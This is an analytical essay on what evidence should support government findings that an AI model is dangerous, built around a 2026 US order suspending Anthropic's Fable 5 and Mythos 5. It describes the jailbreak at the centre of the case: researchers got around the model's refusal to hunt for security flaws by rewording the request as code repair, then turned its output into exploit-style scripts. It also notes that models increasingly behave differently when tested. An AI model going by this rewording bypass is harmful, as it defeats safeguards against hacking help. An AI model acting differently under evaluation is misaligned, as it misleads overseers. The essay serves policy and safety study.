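# Evidentiary standards for government findings that a deployed AI model is dangerous

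## What a finding of danger claims and what can count as evidence for it

A finding of danger is an official conclusion of fact on which a government bases a restriction, a warning or a recall. For example, officials might receive a report that an AI model with millions of users can help attackers break into computer systems. They must then decide what would show that the report is true and the danger serious. The evidentiary standard is the kind and amount of evidence they need before they may make a finding or act on it. These standards are still unsettled for AI models, as became clear in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless pointed out that both sides accept a government's power to restrict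 dangerous AI exports but disagree about how serious a weakness must be, who decides, and on what evidence. Loveless wrote that export law has answered those questions for chips and encryption for decades but has barely begun to answer them for models.

### Five claims in one

"This model is dangerous" looks like a single claim. A government that restricts a model because of it is relying on five:

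1. The model has a dangerous capability: it can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause serious harm.
2. Users can reach that capability despite the model's safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that are there to stop them.
3. The capability gives uplift, meaning harm beyond what people could do with other available tools.
4. Harm is likely, and would be severe.
5. The proposed measure would reduce it.

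Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability can leave the rest of a finding unproved. In a hypothetical case, a security firm gives a model the source code of a file-transfer program. The model finds a flaw and writes a working attack on it, and the firm sends a recording of the session to a ministry. The recording is excellent evidence of capability. But the firm was using a research account on which the developer had switched off the filters, so nobody yet knows whether an ordinary customer could get the same result. A free model that anyone can download finds the same flaw. The program's makers fixed the flaw two years ago, and few machines still run the old version. The ministry proposes to cut off foreign customers, but the attackers it worries about already have the free model. The finding would be wrong even though everything in the recording is true. The same recording would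 have been the start of a strong case if the flaw had been new and in software that hospitals run, and every other model had missed it.

Real experiments also show that a capable model does not always provide uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The models did well on biology benchmarks, and they ran without safety classifiers, so safeguards of that kind could not explain a poor result. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

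The trial failed to show uplift, which is weaker than showing there was none. So few people finished that it could have missed a real effect, and the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, so its result cannot rule out uplift from later ones.

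Results were quite different for biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. The two groups scored about the same only on one set of long virology questions. Officials who saw this experiment alone would conclude that AI gives novices large uplift in biology, while the laboratory trial alone would lead them to conclude that no uplift had been shown. A finding therefore has to specify the task on which it claims uplift and the tools it compares the model with.

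Likely harm requires another kind of evidence, because it depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures likely harm as expected yearly losses in dollars for each type of attack, with and without AI. In its model, current AI raised expected losses in nearly all scenarios. But the inputs were estimates by human experts and by language models standing in for experts. Small changes in several of these inputs can compound into a large change in the total, so a finding based on such a figure should include the estimates behind it.

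### What a jailbreak proves

Reports about AI models often concern jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow if it works for a few requests and universal if it works for most. Anthropic draws this distinction in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and adds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this being true. If it is true, officials would find a narrow jailbreak in any model they examined closely, so finding one is almost no evidence that the model is worse than other models.

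Narrow jailbreaks can still be harmful. One that works for a single request matters a great deal if the answer is a usable attack on a power station, while a universal jailbreak of a weak model may not matter. The breadth of a jailbreak is evidence about access, but what the safeguard was blocking and whether people could get it elsewhere are separate questions.

### Two errors and the burden of proof

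Officials can restrict a model that they mistakenly find dangerous, or they can miss a danger and leave a harmful model in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard leads to fewer mistaken findings but more missed dangers, and reducing both requires better evidence.

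The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The model stays on the market if the government has to prove it dangerous, and comes off if the developer has to prove it safe. Some companies have partly accepted the burden of proving safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A government that treats such a failure to rule out danger as a finding of danger has implicitly shifted the burden to the developer.

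The burden of proof, which determines who must prove a point, is separate from the standard of proof, which determines how strong the proof must be. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), nobody disputed that a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the overtime law. A trial court ruled against the company because it had not proved this by "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the company needed only to show that its claim was more likely true than not, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under that easier standard.

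### The ladder of legal proof

American law ranks its evidentiary standards roughly by how demanding they are. Courts express them in words, but Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, asked 124 judges to express six of them as percentages. The table gives the judges' averages for the five that are relevant here. The survey did not ask about the "substantial evidence" standard.

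| Standard | In plain words | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that justify a closer look | Brief police stop | 42% |
| Reasonable grounds ("probable cause") | A reasonable basis for belief, which may turn out wrong | Arrest or search | 50% |
| Substantial evidence | Enough that a reasonable person might accept the conclusion | Court review of an agency's findings | Not asked |
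| More likely than not ("preponderance") | Anything over even odds | Most civil cases | 54% |
| Clear and convincing | Highly probable | Ending parental rights, removing citizenship | 73% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced | Criminal conviction | 90% |

The judges disagreed considerably about the lower standards of proof. About a fifth put probable cause at 30% or less, and about one in nine put it above 70%. Their average for probable cause was also close to their average for "more likely than not", although the law treats probable cause as the easier test. The judges were a convenience sample of people attending training conferences, but their disagreement was wide enough to suggest that a statute letting officials act on undefined "reasonable grounds" may give them very little guidance.

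Substantial evidence fits awkwardly on the ladder because it is a standard courts use to review an agency's record after the agency has decided, and it does not set how sure the agency should have been. A court that upholds a finding under this standard has not decided that the finding is probably true. The legal publisher Nolo places it between probable cause and preponderance, which is fair as a rough guide to strength. In the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the majority described the threshold as "not high". An employment expert had told a disability hearing how many suitable jobs existed, relying partly on private surveys that she declined to hand over. The justices held, by six votes to three, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, though they added that producing the data would be best practice. By the same reasoning, a finding about an AI model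 might survive in court even if the developer never saw the test behind it.

Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction, describes it as evidence that leaves a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". According to the opinion in *E.M.D. Sales*, civil courts require it only where a statute or the Constitution does, or in rare cases where the government takes unusual coercive action against an individual, such as taking away a person's citizenship. Losing the right to sell a product is quite different from losing citizenship, so a developer could not count on the higher standard unless a legislature wrote it into the statute.

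None of these standards includes a rule for applying it to a finding with five parts. Suppose officials are 60% sure of each claim, given that the ones before it hold. Each claim passes "more likely than not", but the chance that all five are true is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. Officials would need to be about 87% sure of each claim for the whole finding to reach even odds. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. A government may have good reason to act on less than even odds if a missed danger would do far more harm than a mistaken finding, but it should know whether it is using the probability of each claim or of the whole finding.

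### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about a model reaches officials in five main forms, and each supports some claims better than others. Reports from outside researchers, customers or rivals tend to demonstrate a capability on an example the reporter chose. Tests can measure capability and access, and also uplift if the testers run the same requests on other models. Incidents show that harm has happened, but seldom whether it would have happened without the model. The developer's own documents, such as usage logs and safety evaluations, are often the most detailed evidence available, but the developer also has the most to lose from a finding of danger. Secret intelligence may be the only evidence of who intends an attack, but it is also the hardest evidence for a developer to answer.

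Intelligence agencies have for decades had to act on reports they cannot fully check, and three of their terms are useful here. Source reliability is how far officials can trust a source, judging by its record, access and motives. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, regardless of who supplied it. The two are graded separately because even a reliable source sometimes passes on a false report, and unreliable sources are sometimes right. A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is, not how likely the judgment is to be true. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for analysts, reserves "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80% and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst who judges an attack likely on the basis of one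 old report therefore has to add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in the judgment is low.

### Testing a model and questioning an informant

The comparison with intelligence work applies to the person who reports on a model, but not to the model itself. A tester can give a model the same request a thousand times, each time in a fresh session, without the earlier requests affecting the later answers. Testing a human witness, by contrast, changes the witness's memory. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* explains that a police line-up leaves the witness with a memory of the faces in it, so the suspect looks more familiar at the next test even if innocent. Many witnesses who were certain in court had been unsure at first, or had not picked out the suspect at all.

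Repeated questioning can be useful. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, interviewed people twice about a filmed event and got more detail the second time, along with more errors in about the same proportion. But the first interview has already affected the memory behind the second account, and an informant abroad may not be available for a second interview. An analyst with one old account may have no way to check it, whereas officials with a report about a model can usually ask for the exact prompts and settings and have somebody else run them.

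They do need to run them on the same system. Developers can change a model's filters, its hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being sold was the one described in the safety documents. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may otherwise discourage outside evaluation. If an attempt to repeat a jailbreak fails, the original report may have been false, or the developer may have fixed the filter since.

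Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a reassuring result may show only how a model behaves when tested. Uplift is slow to measure because it requires experiments on people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of this kind can take months, while leading models advance from week to week. It proposes predicting uplift from cheaper benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction crosses a set threshold. Until someone validates the statistical model, its predictions are a poor substitute for measuring uplift.

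Test results can also become impossible to reproduce when a provider withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that named fifteen models. Providers had withdrawn ten of them by mid-July 2026, some only a month after the measurements, so nobody can now run the study as designed. Much of its analysis survives only because the researchers had kept 293 raw records as well as the summary figures. A recall can likewise prevent outside testers from checking the evidence for it, since they lose access along with everyone else. Officials who plan a recall have good reason to save the prompts, outputs and settings first, and to arrange for independent testers to keep access to the exact version in dispute.

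## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, especially against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

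Officials defending the order described their evidence but did not release it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and one security expert who read the report that started the dispute.

### Chronology

The account of the first days comes from three news reports: *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The later dates come from *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

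| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Thu 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions a jailbreak of Fable 5 on a White House call about another subject, then speaks to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Herrera and Nolan |
| Thu evening to Fri morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Axios |
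| Fri 12 June, morning | Bessent, the White House chief of staff and others meet | POLITICO |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | POLITICO, from a person close to Anthropic |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |
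| Fri 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | Reddie |
| Tue 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| Wed 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Anthropic |

The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday afternoon. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the order came after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody begged or asked, and that there was only a declared deadline "with no details on the actual threat". Both accounts could be partly true, because the 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm ran out at 2:30 and the letter arrived almost three hours later. An official's statement to Axios that the talks went on for hours "early Friday" is harder to reconcile with a first request around noon. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an overview by the law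 firm Spencer Fane, states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter itself, but by Anthropic's account the order took effect immediately.

Sources also differ on how long the episode lasted. Fortune (2026) put it at two weeks, S&P Global (2026) at roughly two and a half weeks, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* at 20 days. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19 days. The 20-day figure is correct if the count starts with Amazon's warning or includes both end dates. Mayer Brown (2026) places the partial relief of 26 June one week after the order, but it came two weeks after.

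It is also unclear what officials said before the launch. US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew of the planned release and did not object, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had "explicit approval". A failure to object would be much weaker evidence than explicit approval that officials thought the model was safe.

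Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter was a private notice that both models now needed an export licence. The requirement would last until further notice, according to Bloomberg (2026), and Herrera and Nolan report that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered only foreign nationals. But a US official told Axios that Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal. If so, Commerce was using an export rule to force a recall, and it needed a finding that justified taking the models away from Americans too.

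### What Amazon's report showed

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5 after its release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources familiar with Amazon also said that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, not just Fable 5's. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the company was answering an administration request for feedback, but Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on request. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

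Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described a simple experiment. The researchers asked three Anthropic models to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand and in several steps.

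Anthropic also said that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may have been describing the same output, since one way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw. The same script sounds much more dangerous when it is called an exploit than when it is called a patch test.

Sources differ on whose report it was. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* that calls it "the White House's report". Moussouris calls it a third-party research paper, and Anthropic attributes it to Amazon. A separate technical report by the White House would have been a second piece of evidence, but the accounts of the report's contents describe only one.

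The experiment is good evidence that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards for at least one kind of task. The dispute is about how much capability those safeguards were blocking. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, described them as what separated the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the bypass gave users access to much less. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable 5 could produce "proofs of concept", which can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but that only the Mythos models could turn these into complete automated attacks. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

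Amazon's examples cannot settle this, because known and planted flaws are fairly easy targets. Testers would have to use the bypass on difficult, unfamiliar software and compare the results with Mythos 5's on the same software. They would also have to work hard to bring out the most a model can do. None of the accounts describes such a test.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing and sells access to its models. A shutdown would therefore cost Amazon money, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also develops competing models, and a large company has reasons to be helpful when the White House asks for its advice. Anyone with the prompts and the same version of the model could repeat the experiment, so these motives matter mainly for what outsiders cannot check, such as how Jassy described the danger to Bessent.

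### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave no uplift. On 12 June the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. By 30 June it had run wider tests, in which three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company named eight, down to Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

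If these results hold, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials could easily test this claim, since they had the report and could run the same requests on the same eight models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and published neither its prompts nor the number of attempts. The comparison is also limited to Amazon's examples, and the eight models may perform very differently from one another on harder tasks.

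An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That claim concerns Mythos without its safeguards. It answers Anthropic only if the bypass gave Fable 5 users the same abilities, which nobody has publicly tested.

### Who might have used it

Evidence about likely harm was even thinner. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But by Anthropic's account, he did not explain in the letter what officials thought those users could do with Fable 5, or how officials knew.

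The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one person familiar with the matter, the White House had acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article said it was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation was involved and how it had got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

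The claim grew as others repeated it. A day later Nolan attributed it to "unnamed sources", in the plural, and wrote that the government suspected the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. That is a different accusation, since somebody with access to Mythos would not need to jailbreak Fable. Tom's Hardware also repeated the original report. All three articles trace back to one anonymous person, but a reader who saw them all might think three newsrooms had confirmed the story, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting.

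The suspicion may stem from an older dispute. The White House told Axios it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, describe a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut the company off when asked, without any threat. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the suspicion did start with this dispute, it is evidence about how Anthropic chose its Mythos partners and has no bearing on Fable 5's safeguards.

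Officials may have had secret intelligence about another group. If so, they had good reason to keep it from the public, but less reason to keep it from Anthropic. The company retains Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the model was three days old, so Anthropic could have searched everything users had asked it.

### The government's own tests

Anthropic says the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it did not know for certain.

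Officials later said they had not relied on Amazon's word alone. A White House official told POLITICO that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed addressing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the order, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global, he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

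These statements are consistent with either a careful or a hasty investigation. Running a report past the NSA could mean that a team reproduced the bypass on several models, or that one expert read the report and found it plausible. The official who mentioned government tests did not say whether they came before the order. If they did, they were done quickly, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. The government had tested the safeguards before launch, so officials may have had older results to draw on, but those tests had not led them to object.

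None of the officials said who had repeated the bypass, on which version of the model, how often it worked, or what happened when they tried the same requests elsewhere. They also did not mention any dissenting view inside the government. Members of Congress knew little more than the public. A letter to the Commerce Department dated 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), relies on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" even to describe the order's form.

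### The case for acting on 12 June

Much of the case for the order comes from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept Mythos from the public since April because of the damage it could do if misused. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking ranges. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a weakness in those safeguards is more worrying than the same weakness in a less capable system.

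The warning also came from a company that both the government and Anthropic trusted, and that stood to lose money if the models went offline. Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Officials could not know the extent of the bypass, and an attacker might find it at any moment. They could reverse a shutdown within days, but not an attack on a bank or a hospital. In their view, Anthropic was asking for time while hundreds of millions of people had access to models with a known vulnerability.

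This is a reasonable argument for a short interim order while somebody assesses the evidence, but a weaker argument that the model was dangerous, because it relies on how little officials knew. The calls from other companies would strengthen the case if those companies had found something independently, but Axios does not name them or say what they reported, and some may only have been passing on Amazon's news. Sacks's account was also secondhand. He presented it as what he believed after talking to "folks inside and outside government", and he had been accusing Anthropic for months of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. He denied any link between the order and the administration's earlier quarrel with the company over military use of its models, which had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

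Sacks and other officials put great weight on Amodei's alleged refusal to fix the jailbreak. POLITICO reported that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first said it would do nothing, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. President Trump's comments a week later fit less easily with the officials' account. When Axios (2026) asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a national security threat, he replied "not now, but a week ago, maybe", and praised Amodei for responding "very quickly" and "very responsibly".

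Even a flat refusal would have shown only that the government had to compel Anthropic to take the models offline. Anthropic's manner and seriousness in responding to the news had no bearing on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Yet one person familiar with the government's thinking told POLITICO that Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" was the crux of the issue. If that is accurate, the officials' finding was partly about the company rather than the models.

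### The case against it

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models could find them too. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and a confirmed finding of danger would have been very expensive. That is a reason for someone else to repeat its tests, though their factual claims are specific enough that a false one would be easy to expose.

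Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that Amazon had found a bypass at all. She considered fixing flawed code and testing the repair to be what defenders most need from a model. Her relevant experience included a seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and years of work renegotiating an international export-control agreement that had accidentally covered defensive security research. That work also suggests that she came to the case with firm views on export controls. Anthropic picked her as a reviewer and gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her, according to the *Atlantic* article that Willison quotes. The administration reportedly regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which is irrelevant to whether she summarised the report correctly. A second reader chosen by Amazon or the government would have been a better check.

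Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June, about 100 when Kahn wrote the next day, and nearly 150 in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), published on the 16th. The signers included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their signatures can't be counted as reviews of the evidence. The letter is better evidence of what other models could already do and what defenders lose when a good tool disappears, because the signers knew both at first hand. If attackers could get the same help from Chinese models while American defenders lost Fable 5, the order may have made software less safe.

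The letter's argument also differed from Anthropic's. Its signers wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building attacks, so even a complete jailbreak would have given attackers little. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is uniquely good at this and that the bypass did not reach those abilities. If so, a complete jailbreak would be very serious, and the danger depends on how far Amazon's technique could go. Officials could have accepted Anthropic's description of Mythos and still rejected its reassurance about Fable.

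### How the order ended

Herrera and Nolan report that senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by the Sunday after the order, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The government first eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He exempted a list of approved organisations, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for users the government had approved. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended on the filters.

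Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about this technique but at least partly right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

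According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate, Anthropic made more, and the heads of various agencies gradually gave their approval. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap. But if CAISI thought so well of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government considered them too weak for public use. Spencer Fane presents CAISI's verdict as independent validation of the new classifier, though the wording is Anthropic's.

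In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote that its testers had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. She said the model now performed well in most fields "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities", but she did not say that the earlier version had given them such capabilities.

Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, which drew on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving government testers early access to models and safeguards, and providing computing power for joint research. These commitments would be useful to the government whether or not Fable 5 had been dangerous. Because the controls ended after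 both a repair and these concessions, their end does not show how much danger officials thought the repair had removed.

The case also does not show whether the finding was right. Closing the gap was sensible even if the risk was small, and nobody could exploit it while the models were offline. Nor can a single case show how often governments make mistaken findings of this kind. It does show that officials can restrict a model used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing a test result, and that ordinary records could have narrowed the dispute considerably. The prompts, the exact version of the model and the results for a few competing models would have been enough to check Anthropic's claim about uplift.

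Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added capability. It would probably score high on how easy it is to find, since it took only a change of wording and the press soon described it. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh a jailbreak that is easy to find but adds little capability, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in that decision.

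The Commerce Department has not committed to any scale. In the letter of 30 June, which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so. Anthropic cannot tell from the letter whether a narrow jailbreak found by another researcher would be enough to take Fable 5 offline again.

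## Investigations of intelligence findings that rested on one source

The order against Fable 5 began with one company's report, and outsiders still cannot tell whether officials interpreted it correctly. Some older findings are easier to judge because investigators later obtained the files and questioned the informant, or because other scientists examined the evidence. Several turned out to be wrong or remain unproved, and investigators documented in unusual detail how officials came to rely on them.

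### How one informant became a national finding

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. President George W. Bush later appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study*, published in 2005, traces the change largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories that made germs for weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence that these factories existed.

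Curveball fled to Europe in the late 1990s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, he was giving information to Germany's intelligence service by 2000. The Germans passed it to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him to the CIA and other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. He said Iraq had built seven mobile plants, that one had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

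The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying he would refuse to talk to them. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated this into a Western European language, and American officers then translated the reports back into English, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A CIA analyst told the committee that the translations had caused misunderstandings.

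Nobody on the American side took full responsibility for checking him. The Defense HUMINT Service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the question of credibility to the analysts who read the reports. Those analysts could judge whether a mobile factory was technically plausible, but they could not find out from their desks whether Curveball had ever worked in one. Meanwhile the wording became steadily more certain:

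| When | Who | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | US intelligence agencies jointly | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | The CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
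| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has transportable facilities", according to multiple sources |
| February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell, to the UN | "An eyewitness" supervised one of the facilities |

The Silberman-Robb Commission found that analysts who used the word "credible" apparently meant only that Curveball's descriptions were technically plausible. The word misled people, because a policymaker would naturally have thought it meant that someone had checked Curveball himself and found him trustworthy.

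### The warnings and where they stopped

The only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA. In May 2000 he went to find out whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, either of which would have supported the story of the accident. The result was inconclusive. But Curveball seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said a meeting was impossible partly because he didn't speak English.

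By early 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and could not locate him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Most of these early warnings concerned his character. They were a reason for caution and more checking, but they did not show that he was lying, because someone who drank heavily and disappeared could still have worked in a weapons factory.

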